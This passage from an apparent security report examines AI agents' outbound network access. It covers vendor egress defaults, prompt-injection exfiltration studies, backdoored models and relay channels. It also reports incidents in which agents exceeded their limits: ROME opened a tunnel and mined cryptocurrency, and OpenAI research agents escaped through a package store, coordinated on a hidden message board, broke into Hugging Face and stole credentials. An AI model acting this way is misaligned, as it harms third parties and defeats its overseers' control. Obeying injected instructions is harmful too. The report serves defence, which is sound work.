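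Vendors also offer remote control of agents. Claude Code's Remote Control lets a user start a task at a desk and continue it from a phone. According to Anthropic, the session on the user's machine makes only outbound HTTPS requests and never opens an inbound port. The session registers with Anthropic's service when the user turns the feature on, then polls for work. Once the user connects from the phone, Anthropic's server passes messages between the phone and the session over a streaming connection. If the machine sleeps or loses its network, Claude Code reconnects automatically.

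This combines the polling and relay methods from the previous section, and it gives the person on the phone access to the laptop's files, tools and attached tool servers. It meets the second, third and fourth conditions by design. Whether it meets the first depends on how one counts the parties, because the user is at both ends but the data passes through Anthropic, which also stores the transcript while the link is active. Anyone who takes over the user's account could steer the agent from their own phone.

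The Trusted Devices setting, which is off by default, reduces that risk by requiring a registered device and a sign-in within the past 18 hours. If an organisation turns it on, sessions already running continue without these requirements until they end.

Remote Control starts only when the user asks for it, unless the user or an administrator has set it to connect automatically. On Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner of the organisation's account must first allow it. A settings file inside a code project can turn automatic connection off but not on, so downloading somebody else's project does not start a connection. The firewall is a poor place to block the feature because the feature's traffic goes through the same Anthropic service that Claude Code uses to reach the model. Anthropic provides a setting that disables Remote Control.

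The same connection can carry messages between a user's own sessions on different machines without any direct connection between the machines. An internal firewall would then have no traffic between them to inspect.

Companies can also run Claude Code sessions on their own machines while Anthropic keeps the job queue. The company's machine polls that queue over outbound HTTPS, and Anthropic says that it "never connects into your network". That is accurate in networking terms, but the queue still determines which jobs the machine runs.

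OpenClaw-style agents often take orders through messaging services. Pirch and colleagues describe a gateway that decides who may contact the agent, for example by pairing it with a user's device or keeping a list of approved accounts. The gateway checks who sent a message, but not who wrote the web pages and documents that the agent reads while carrying out the user's request.

### What ends with the session and what survives it

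When the user closes an agent that has only a fetch tool, the loop stops and the channel ends. The outsider cannot restart the loop. A channel outlasts the session only if something remains that can act on its own, restart the loop, or influence the next session.

| What remains | What it needs to have an effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Background process | Nothing further | Stopping the process or restarting the machine, or a time limit |
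| Scheduled task | Its timer | Deleting the task |
| Stored memory or instruction file | A later session that loads it | Removing the text |
| Saved permission for a host | A later session that contacts the host | Removing the rule |
| Credential that an outsider has copied | Nothing on the original machine | Revoking the credential |

A background process matters most on a user's own machine, where it can run long after the agent closes, whereas it has less time to run in a hosted environment. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a command that exceeds its timeout moves to the background, where by default it can run for up to 30 more minutes. The virtual machine pauses after a few minutes without activity. To speed up later sessions, Anthropic also stores a prepared copy of each environment, which contains files but no running processes.

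Some files can start a new process after the one that wrote them has ended. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks shell commands from changing certain files, even in folders where they can otherwise write. The protected files include shell startup scripts, the agent's own settings, its list of scheduled tasks and the hooks that run automatically during work on code. Turning off the sandbox's filesystem isolation removes this protection. Anthropic warns that without this isolation an agent could alter system files to gain network access, so a network filter on the user's machine depends partly on file controls.

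Scheduled tasks restart the loop for the attacker. Anthropic says its scheduled routines run in the same kind of cloud environment as user-started sessions, and the environment's settings control their network access. If a planted instruction has changed what a routine does, it takes effect each time the routine runs, even if no one is watching.

Stored memory can preserve an instruction while no process is running and no connection is open. In the design that Pirch and colleagues describe, the runtime retrieves relevant memories at each new event and adds them to the system prompt, which sets out the agent's identity and rules. A sentence saved from a web page could therefore reappear days later among the operator's own instructions. An instruction file in a code project can have the same effect. Anthropic's cloud sessions start from a fresh copy of the project and can load this file, so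 an agent that changes it and saves the change to the project may also affect sessions on other people's machines.

An outsider who obtains a password or access token can use it from anywhere, without the agent or its machine, and none of that later traffic passes through the egress filter. Vendors try to keep credentials away from the agent for this reason. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic offers to store keys outside the session's virtual machine, where a proxy adds them to requests for the hosts the user has named. The default protection is weaker on a user's own machine, where commands can read credential files even with Claude Code's sandbox on, unless the user has listed those files for protection.

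After a user stops the program that serves Remote Control sessions, running the same command again within about four hours can restore them. Someone has to run the command on the machine, so a user cannot restore the sessions from the phone alone.

### Defaults in current products

Most users keep a product's default settings, so the defaults largely determine how many agents have a persistent channel. The products below differ in what they block and which processes the block covers.

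Three of them are general environments for running agents or their code. Docker Sandboxes send all permitted traffic through a proxy on the user's machine. Vercel, a hosting company, offers sandboxes for running untrusted code, including code written by AI. NemoClaw runs an OpenClaw agent inside a restricted environment. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?*, NemoClaw blocks every destination its policy file does not list. Each rule in that file can name a host, a port, an HTTP method, a path and the program allowed to make the connection.

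| Product | Documentation as of | Default outbound rule | What the rule covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a user's machine (OpenAI) | 7 June 2026 | Off for commands; search uses a stored index | Commands and the programs they start | The user, within any limits set by an administrator |
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | 9 May 2026 | Off while the agent works | The agent's phase; setup scripts have full access | Whoever configures the environment |
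| Claude Code on a user's machine (Anthropic) | 21 October 2026 | Sandbox off, so no network filter; permission rules still apply | When on, shell commands only | The user, unless an administrator locks the setting |
| Claude Code cloud (Anthropic) | 22 November 2026 | Preset allowlist | Most session traffic; GitHub, connected MCP services and hosts with stored keys take other routes | The environment's owner, or an organisation Owner if it is shared |
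| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | 25 August 2026 | Firewall on, with a recommended allowlist | Processes started through the agent's shell tool; not MCP servers or setup steps | Repository administrators, unless the organisation decides |
| Cursor cloud agents (Cursor) | 30 April 2026 | Everything allowed | The cloud agent | The user, unless an Enterprise administrator locks the setting |
| Docker Sandboxes (Docker) | 25 May 2026 | The user chooses at first start; without a rule, blocked | All traffic from the sandbox | The user, unless the organisation sets the rules |
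| Vercel Sandbox (Vercel) | 15 April 2026 | Everything allowed | The whole sandbox | The developer, even while the sandbox runs |
| NemoClaw (NVIDIA) | 12 June 2026 | Everything blocked unless listed | The sandbox | Whoever can edit the policy file |

An agent that runs commands in Cursor's cloud or an unmodified Vercel sandbox can use a full channel from the start. Vercel described access as unrestricted in a post announcing finer controls, which let a developer open the network to install software and close it before untrusted code runs. Access stays unrestricted until the developer's program changes the default.

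Claude Code on a user's machine is harder to classify. Without the sandbox, a command that the user or a permission rule has approved can connect anywhere. The main control is the decision to run the command, and a person who approves a test suite may not know that it contacts a server. With the sandbox on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and the user, or the classifier in auto mode, must approve each new host. In the mode that skips permission prompts, however, commands can reach hosts outside the list unless the user or an administrator has enforced a strict list.

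Codex on a user's machine has the stricter default, with network access for commands turned off. If the user turns it on and changes nothing else, commands get unrestricted direct access, because the setting that limits them to chosen domains is separate and also off by default. OpenAI says its own staff instead run Codex under a managed policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

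The cloud version's default has been stable. Internet access was off by default when OpenAI first added it, according to Willison's *Codex agent internet access*. In August 2026, Daljeet's *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official* quoted the same default from OpenAI's documentation.

Daljeet argues that defaults of this kind give weak protection across an organisation, because anyone under pressure to finish work may switch one off. His company sells network controls for agents, but some of the products' own rules support his argument. In Cursor, a user's setting overrides the team's unless the company has an Enterprise plan and an administrator locks the team's setting. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central control of the Copilot firewall in April, but by default the setting is still made separately for each repository.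 Daljeet also worries that agents start other agents whose settings nobody has reviewed. Claude Code's subagents, at least, use the same sandbox configuration as the session that started them.

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the retry may need approval from the user or a classifier, or it may need no approval. If an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can disable these retries.

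Infrastructure that was not designed for agents may have no outbound restrictions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, lets every container connect out until someone applies a network policy that restricts it, and the policy works only if the network software supports it. Google offers an Agent Sandbox for its Kubernetes service, which Daljeet describes as a way to isolate untrusted agent code from the underlying machine. This isolation is separate from limits on where the code may connect.

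Other vendors leave the decision to the customer. Kiro's *Internet Access* lists three levels for Amazon's web-based coding agent: the minimum connections it needs, common software sources, and the open internet. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes two separate settings for Azure sandboxes: whether to allow or deny traffic by default, and how closely to inspect it. With inspection set to "None", traffic bypasses the egress policy.

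## Attackers who steer an agent through its own outbound access

An attacker can steer an agent without connecting to the machine it runs on, by planting text in a web page, an email or a stored record that one of the agent's tools will retrieve. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that this text can affect which tool the model calls next, the arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. The model may then send data to an address the attacker chose, and the reply may contain another instruction.

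### A single leak and continuing control

For a single leak, the agent only has to send data out, without receiving further commands. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites three preconditions from Simon Willison: the agent reads untrusted material, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. Because the attacker writes the instruction in advance, the leak can include only what the agent has access to when it follows that instruction.

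According to Brodt and colleagues, an attacker can keep control of an agent only if the attacker's instructions persist beyond a single model response and the application fetches further instructions from the internet. The attacker can then read the first results and decide what to order next. A defender who finds one suspicious request therefore also needs to know what came back and whether the agent acted on it.

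### 480 attempts to make an agent leak

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured single leaks. The researchers, all at eBay, built an agent that automatically previews any web address in a user's message. The agent retrieves the page and gives its title, description and text to the model before the model answers. They used qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and ran it on their own hardware.

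The researchers placed a secret in the model's context and gave the model a tool for making web requests. The user always asked the model to summarise a page. One local server supplied malicious pages, and another recorded any request that reached the attacker's address. The instructions planted in the pages presented the request to that address as a routine technical step.

Lan and colleagues put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked the model to send the secret whole or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

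A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent. No request reached it in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Redirects made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the instruction when the model sent the secret whole. Asking the model to send the secret in fragments reduced the number of successful runs from 238 of 240 to 185 of 240.

The researchers measured network traffic because the agent's answer usually gave no sign of the attack. In 95 per cent of successful attacks, the user received a harmless response and the sensitive data left only through the network request. A safety test that read only the answers would have caught about 21 of the 423 successful attacks.

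Fragments were also harder to recognise. The first request contained identifiable sensitive data in 96.7 per cent of the runs that sent the secret whole, but in only 26.3 per cent of those that split it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper reports an even lower figure for the first three requests combined, which is impossible under its own definition. Its tables also do not show how often all four fragments arrived.

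Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one of the most successful versions of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body and the secret sent whole. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send a request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
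| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Enforced allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The warning helped somewhat, but the tags alone did nothing. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) suggests this is because the model receives the whole conversation as one continuous sequence, in which only markers separate instructions from tool results. Extra tags add more markers but don't create a barrier between the two.

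The allowlist result is the easiest to interpret. The model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the filter blocked each attempt, regardless of how the page had influenced the model.

The other network results are weaker evidence. The block on suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which is in the address used in the paper's own example attack. An attacker could choose a less obvious address, so a list of permitted hosts is safer. The two content filters act on finished requests, so they should not change how many requests the model tries to make, yet attempts fell to seven with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is checking for it, but do not explain how the model would detect the filter.

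The test was easy even for the allowlist, because the attacker's domain was not on it. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents that Brodt and colleagues list, an outsider could pay $5 for an expired domain that was still on the allowlist. The fix is to remove domains from the list when their owners give them up.

The success rate in a commercial product could be higher or lower than 88 per cent. Lan and colleagues made the attack easier by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model a minimal system prompt. They also made it harder by using simple, undisguised instructions, which is why they call their success rates a lower bound. They tested only one model, but expect that larger models may be more vulnerable because those models follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

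### Requests from inside an application's trust boundary

Results from seven models are evidence against that expectation. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) studied agents that run inside a web application and can therefore reach services that outsiders cannot. These services are inside the application's trust boundary, where programs often accept requests without checking who sent them.

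The test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its assistant runs on the server and has one tool, which fetches any address the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete them. That service listens only on the loopback address, which a machine uses to contact itself, so the assistant can reach it through the tool even though a remote user cannot connect to it.

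In four of the five attacks, the attacker typed instructions into the public chat that told the assistant to check whether a port was open, read user records, change records, or make a change that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when another user asked about the concert. The table shows successes out of ten trials, which the researchers ran in April 2026. The last column shows results for a version of the application whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

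| Model | Check a port | Read records | Change records | Change with empty reply | Planted review, list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

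GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt, although both can use tools well. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers did not refine their attacks against particular models and ran each set of ten trials in a single conversation. A model that had refused once could therefore see its own refusal during later attempts. Claude's refusals became shorter with repetition, and the last were almost single words.

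The list in the system prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but Llama 3.3 still followed the planted review in all ten trials, up from six without the list. The list may not have caused the increase, because the researchers also changed the review to claim that the list had been extended. On GPT-oss, the review's successes fell from five to zero. A list in the prompt works only if the model obeys it, whereas the allowlist in *Silent Egress* worked even though the model kept trying to reach the attacker.

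Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian demonstrated single disclosures and changes, not continuing control through the agent's outbound access. In the direct attacks, the attacker sent each order through the public chat and read the result there. In their planted-review example, the assistant showed the private records to the innocent user who had asked about the concert. The attacker would have needed another way to collect those records, but an order to delete a record does damage even if the attacker never sees a reply.

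At the network level, the researchers recommend denying outbound requests by default and allowing only trusted destinations. Unless there is a clear operational need, they would block requests to:

- loopback, private and link-local addresses (the last work only on the local network segment)
- internal DNS names and administrative services
- the metadata services from which cloud machines obtain their settings and credentials

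They also want administrative services to authenticate every caller instead of trusting requests because of where they come from. They did not test these network rules. The rules have to apply where the tool runs. A firewall at the edge of the network could not have protected TicketOracle, because a request from a machine to itself never reaches that firewall.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian emphasize checks in the application even more. TicketOracle could accept only a concert's identifier from the model, check it and build the address itself, so the model couldn't supply the address of an internal service.

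### Cases of continuing control

Published examples of continuing control are rarer. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and only two reach the command-and-control stage in their table.

The earlier case is an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT. A web page caused ChatGPT to save to its long-term memory instructions to keep fetching new commands from reports on GitHub. The attacker could then use GitHub to change what ChatGPT did without getting it to read the original page again.

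The other, Reprompt, targeted Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 and led to continuous data theft. Its instructions persisted only within the session, so an attacker can keep control without using the agent's long-term memory if the session stays open long enough.

In two more of the 36 cases, a web page led an agent to run conventional malware, which then connected to an outside control server. The agents were Claude's computer-use tool, in October 2024, and the coding agent Devin, in August 2025. Brodt and colleagues do not mark either case as command and control in their table, presumably because the malware, not the model, carried out the later orders. For a defender, these cases are at least as serious as the ones they do mark, since the malware can keep running after the agent stops.

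The model itself can also be the source of the attack. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained three open-weight models to send stored user details to an attacker's server when ordinary subject words appeared. This worked in over 94 per cent of triggered queries. They estimated but did not measure how far the server's replies could draw out more details over several turns. They recommend restricting web tools to vetted hosts and limiting each tool's traffic volume and use of random-looking text in addresses, but did not test these measures.

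### A model provider as the relay

In one confirmed intrusion, attackers maintained control through an AI company's service, although no AI agent took part. Microsoft's incident response team discovered the backdoor they used, SesameOp, in July 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The attackers had already been in the victim's network for several months, and Microsoft concluded that their aim was long-term espionage.

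SesameOp used OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers create and store custom assistants. The attackers left encrypted commands there as messages. The program on the infected machine checked for them, ran them locally and posted the encrypted results back to OpenAI. The attackers could also instruct it to wait before checking again. This was a polling channel with a relay, and it met all four conditions for a persistent channel.

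SesameOp used OpenAI's service only to store and pass on messages, and no model read or followed the commands in them. It did not exploit a flaw or misconfiguration in the service. OpenAI disabled an API key and account that the attackers had apparently used. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models.

An agent that uses a hosted model cannot work without access to the provider, so an administrator may permit the provider's address and treat the traffic as harmless. A firewall rule that checks only the host name permits traffic to every account on that host, including an attacker's. A safer rule would allow only the agent's runtime to connect, through a proxy that adds the company's own key and refuses requests with any other key.

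OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, which would end this method. The same risk exists in any provider feature that stores text and returns it to whoever holds the key. Microsoft published a search query that shows which programs connect to OpenAI's API, on how many devices and on how many days. A connection to the API from a machine that has no reason to run an AI agent deserves investigation.

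### How often this happens outside the laboratory

A laboratory success rate gives the chance of a leak once an agent has read a hostile page, so estimating the number of leaks also requires knowing how often agents read such pages. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 pages a day and one page in a million is hostile. They would read a hostile page about once every 100 days. If they obeyed it 88 per cent of the time, the company would have about three leaks a year; at 1 per cent, it would have about one every 27 years. The page numbers are invented, and the calculation does not apply to an attacker who emails a chosen victim.

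In April 2026, Google published a study of how much hostile text exists on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Many of the matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The genuine instructions to AI systems included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests to stay away.

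Only a small number aimed to steal data, and Google found these crude. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

The scan also missed many places where an attacker might plant text. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a web archive does not include private email or company documents. Many of the attacks on workplace assistants that Brodt and colleagues list came through these private sources.

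Security companies have reported live examples too. Forcepoint found working examples of hostile instructions on public websites in the same month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also reported attacks on the live web in *Fooling AI Agents*. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says Unit 42 documented 22 techniques and what it called the first observed use of planted text to evade an AI review of advertisements. That text targeted the review's verdict, so the case is not evidence that data left through an agent.

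Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, cited the Google and Forcepoint research and wrote that attacks on production systems were resulting in data theft and stolen credentials. This claim goes further than Google's report. Google found instructions that would steal data if an agent obeyed them, but it identified no agent that had obeyed them and no victim.

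Such leaks could be common even if few victims are confirmed. In most of the successful attacks in *Silent Egress*, the user received a normal answer, and the only evidence was a web request. An organisation that keeps no record of its agents' outbound requests may be unable to discover a leak afterwards.

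## Agents that opened outside channels without being told to

In the cases below, the agents' developers gave them tasks or tests, and the agents then made tool calls that reached machines the work did not involve. No outsider appears to have steered the agents.

### A tunnel out of ROME's training servers

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source model for running agents. The team trained it partly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Two paragraphs in the safety data section of the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describe what happened.

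During training, the model ran commands in sandboxes that a system called ROCK created and supervised. ROCK includes a proxy that controls outbound access and can apply a separate egress policy to each sandbox. The report presents these policies as a way to limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, but its account of the episode does not specify which policy, if any, applied at the time. The traffic may have passed through a strict filter or been unfiltered.

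Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall first flagged the problem early one morning, when it detected a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured egress control or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the outbound traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started the calls that produced the traffic.

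In one instance, the agent opened and used a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address over SSH, a standard protocol for encrypted remote login. It also diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow*, the tunnel and the mining were not requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

### Competing explanations for the tunnel

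The developers conclude that reinforcement learning produced this behaviour as an "instrumental" side effect, meaning it served some other goal. Their best evidence is that the firewall's timestamps matched the agent's tool calls over several runs, a pattern that a one-off break-in would not produce. But they do not explain how a tunnel or a mining program could have raised the model's score, and without such a link there is little reason to call the behaviour instrumental.

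The same evidence is also consistent with ROME having opened a tunnel for no purpose. Its training data included terminal sessions from developer forums, some of them about system administration, where tunnels are common. A model that tries many commands in search of a reward may open a tunnel simply because it saw tunnels in training.

An outsider could also have influenced the agent through the materials it worked with. The developers drew tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an automated process built a working environment for each task. A poisoned package or hidden instruction in one of those repositories could have led the agent to start a mining program that made money for an attacker. The developers rule out the task prompts as the source, but a planted instruction would normally be in a file or a tool result. The full logs might settle the question, but the report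 does not include them.

Misconfiguration, the team's other early suspicion, could explain how the traffic got out. It cannot explain why the agent sent it.

The most useful fact missing from the report is who owns the outside address. A tunnel works only if a server at that address accepts the login. Some public tunnelling services accept anyone, and a connection to one of those would be consistent with an agent acting alone. A private server would suggest that a person had set it up or that the agent had found credentials. The report also omits the tunnel's date and duration, and whether anyone outside ever sent anything back through it.

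The same people built the model, investigated the incident and wrote the only first-hand account, which mentions no outside review. There is fairly good evidence that the agent's tool calls caused the traffic, but explanations of why it made them are still guesses.

### A package proxy as the only door

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is much better documented, because the victim and an outside reviewer also published accounts. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own.

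In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The research model did most of what followed.

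The agents worked in containers with a shell and other tools. OpenAI did not give these containers direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Artifactory had internet access and fetched packages from public registries for them.

On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through it, an example of transitive reach. OpenAI has since barred high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access.

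A filter in front of the containers would have detected only traffic to an approved internal service, and a filter at the network edge would have detected a package store making outside requests, which is normal for a package store. From there the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face calls this outside machine the agents' base for control, staging and egress throughout the campaign. The machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents got in by submitting malicious datasets for Hugging Face's own systems to process.

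The agents also communicated by leaving notes in Artifactory, a package store they shared, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents communicating this way between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and a staff member from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked on the review under contract.

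Once one agent had posted a working method or a password on the board, the others, including agents that started days later, could use it instead of finding their own way out.

### From the first warning to containment

OpenAI's staff had seen related activity weeks before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not download, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began to answer them. The table lists the warnings, starting when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory.

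| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this time an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects a sweep of network ports inside the research environment | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
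| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory fail | Responders find that agents have administrator access, and take Artifactory offline |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online | OpenAI closes the known flaws and resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
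| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual identity-related activity | OpenAI begins to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, blocks the evaluation and cuts the research containers' outbound access |
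| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The first containment measures came about 55 days after staff first observed the activity and 23 days after the first security alert. Those who responded on 27 June already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of this by early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

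The repair of 5 and 6 July closed particular flaws, but the rebuilt package store still fetched material from outside for containers that ran untrusted work. The agents found another flaw less than two days after the store came online.

Hugging Face was quicker. Agents first ran a command on one of its machines on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the last action in the company's reconstruction came about 46 hours later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. The company could not yet say which model had driven the attack. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

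A further case occurred on 20 September 2026, despite OpenAI's July containment. An agent in a training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### Orders by way of a public dataset

On the evening of 11 July, an agent built a tool to control the compromised Hugging Face machines remotely. The agents placed commands in a file in a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform. A script on each compromised machine fetched the file every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the output to the same dataset, so the agents never connected to the machines directly. When the script started, it also identified its machine to the agents, so they could tell how many they had.

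This combines a relay with polling at the same five-second interval as the earlier example. The agents ran code on 41 machines in all. If every machine had polled at that rate, the dataset would have received about eight requests a second.

Traffic through this relay was hard to block because the compromised machines routinely connected to the platform to process its datasets. A rule that allowed the platform by name also allowed the command channel. The pattern of requests was more unusual than the destination, since a machine that processes data has little reason to fetch one small file every five seconds and write back to the same place.

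A LessWrong post, *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, reports that outside investigators also found traces of the channel. Public metadata exposed scripts that named the datasets used to collect results. Many of the scripts had "c2" in their names, the usual abbreviation for command and control. The investigators remark that players in a hacking exercise label scripts this openly, but a real attacker would be unlikely to. They stopped when they found keys that the agents had taken, and contacted Hugging Face.

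The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 switched channels when one failed, so blocking one route did not end the campaign. This account comes from Hugging Face passages that the link blogger skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Each short-lived environment started from scratch, but the agents rebuilt their tools and recovered their channels. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, which made the successful ones hard to pick out.

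### Access that outlives the connection

Cutting off the script would have closed one channel, but the agents had collected many credentials that gave them other ways in. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents took production credentials from Hugging Face's systems, including keys for its cloud accounts, code store and virtual private network.

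The network key was the most directly relevant to firewalls. The agents used it to add the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. That outside machine could then reach code repositories that network controls had shielded from the internet. The controls still worked as designed, but they now treated the agents' machine as part of the private network.

OpenAI observes that agents in its own environment did not need to keep an implant running on the target, because they could create fresh administrator credentials. The evidence comes from 19 July and concerns a different internal model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Its agents found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store, including what they needed to forge administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted.

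That remark does not apply to Hugging Face's machines, where the polling script was an implant in the ordinary sense. Rebuilding a machine removes a script, but access through credentials needs a different remedy. Revoking a stolen password ends the access it gave. However, an intruder who holds the key that signs credentials can replace each revoked credential with a new one until the defender changes the signing key and rejects everything signed with the old one.

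In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents had also used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to machines inside the network. A block on inbound connections stops protecting a network once someone inside can change it, and these load balancers may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to inbound traffic.

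### Tasks that no model had solved

Across all of OpenAI's attempts, its models have never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

At least some of these tasks are probably impossible, because the benchmark asks for an attack that uses a specified vulnerability, and not every vulnerability can support one. METR explains that the impossible tasks were included by accident, because it is not always easy to tell in advance whether a vulnerability can support an attack. An agent given an impossible task could only give up or look for another way to score, and OpenAI had trained its research model to keep going.

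The link between impossible tasks and joining the board could still be partly indirect. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join, and agents on unsolved tasks would tend to use more of their allowance. Training also mattered, since agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as the runs that produced the research model went on, and some of that probing was rewarded. The 47-fold difference therefore does not separate the effect of an impossible task from the effects of longer effort and earlier rewards.

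The pattern predates ExploitGym. In the training run of 8 May, a spreadsheet task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent had no permitted way to open, so the agent tried to make the package store fetch them. That attempt failed. The agent that left the first note on 12 May also lacked a file that its task required. Checking that a task can be completed with the access provided is therefore a security measure, and one that takes little effort, though OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to check every task.

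### Where the accounts disagree

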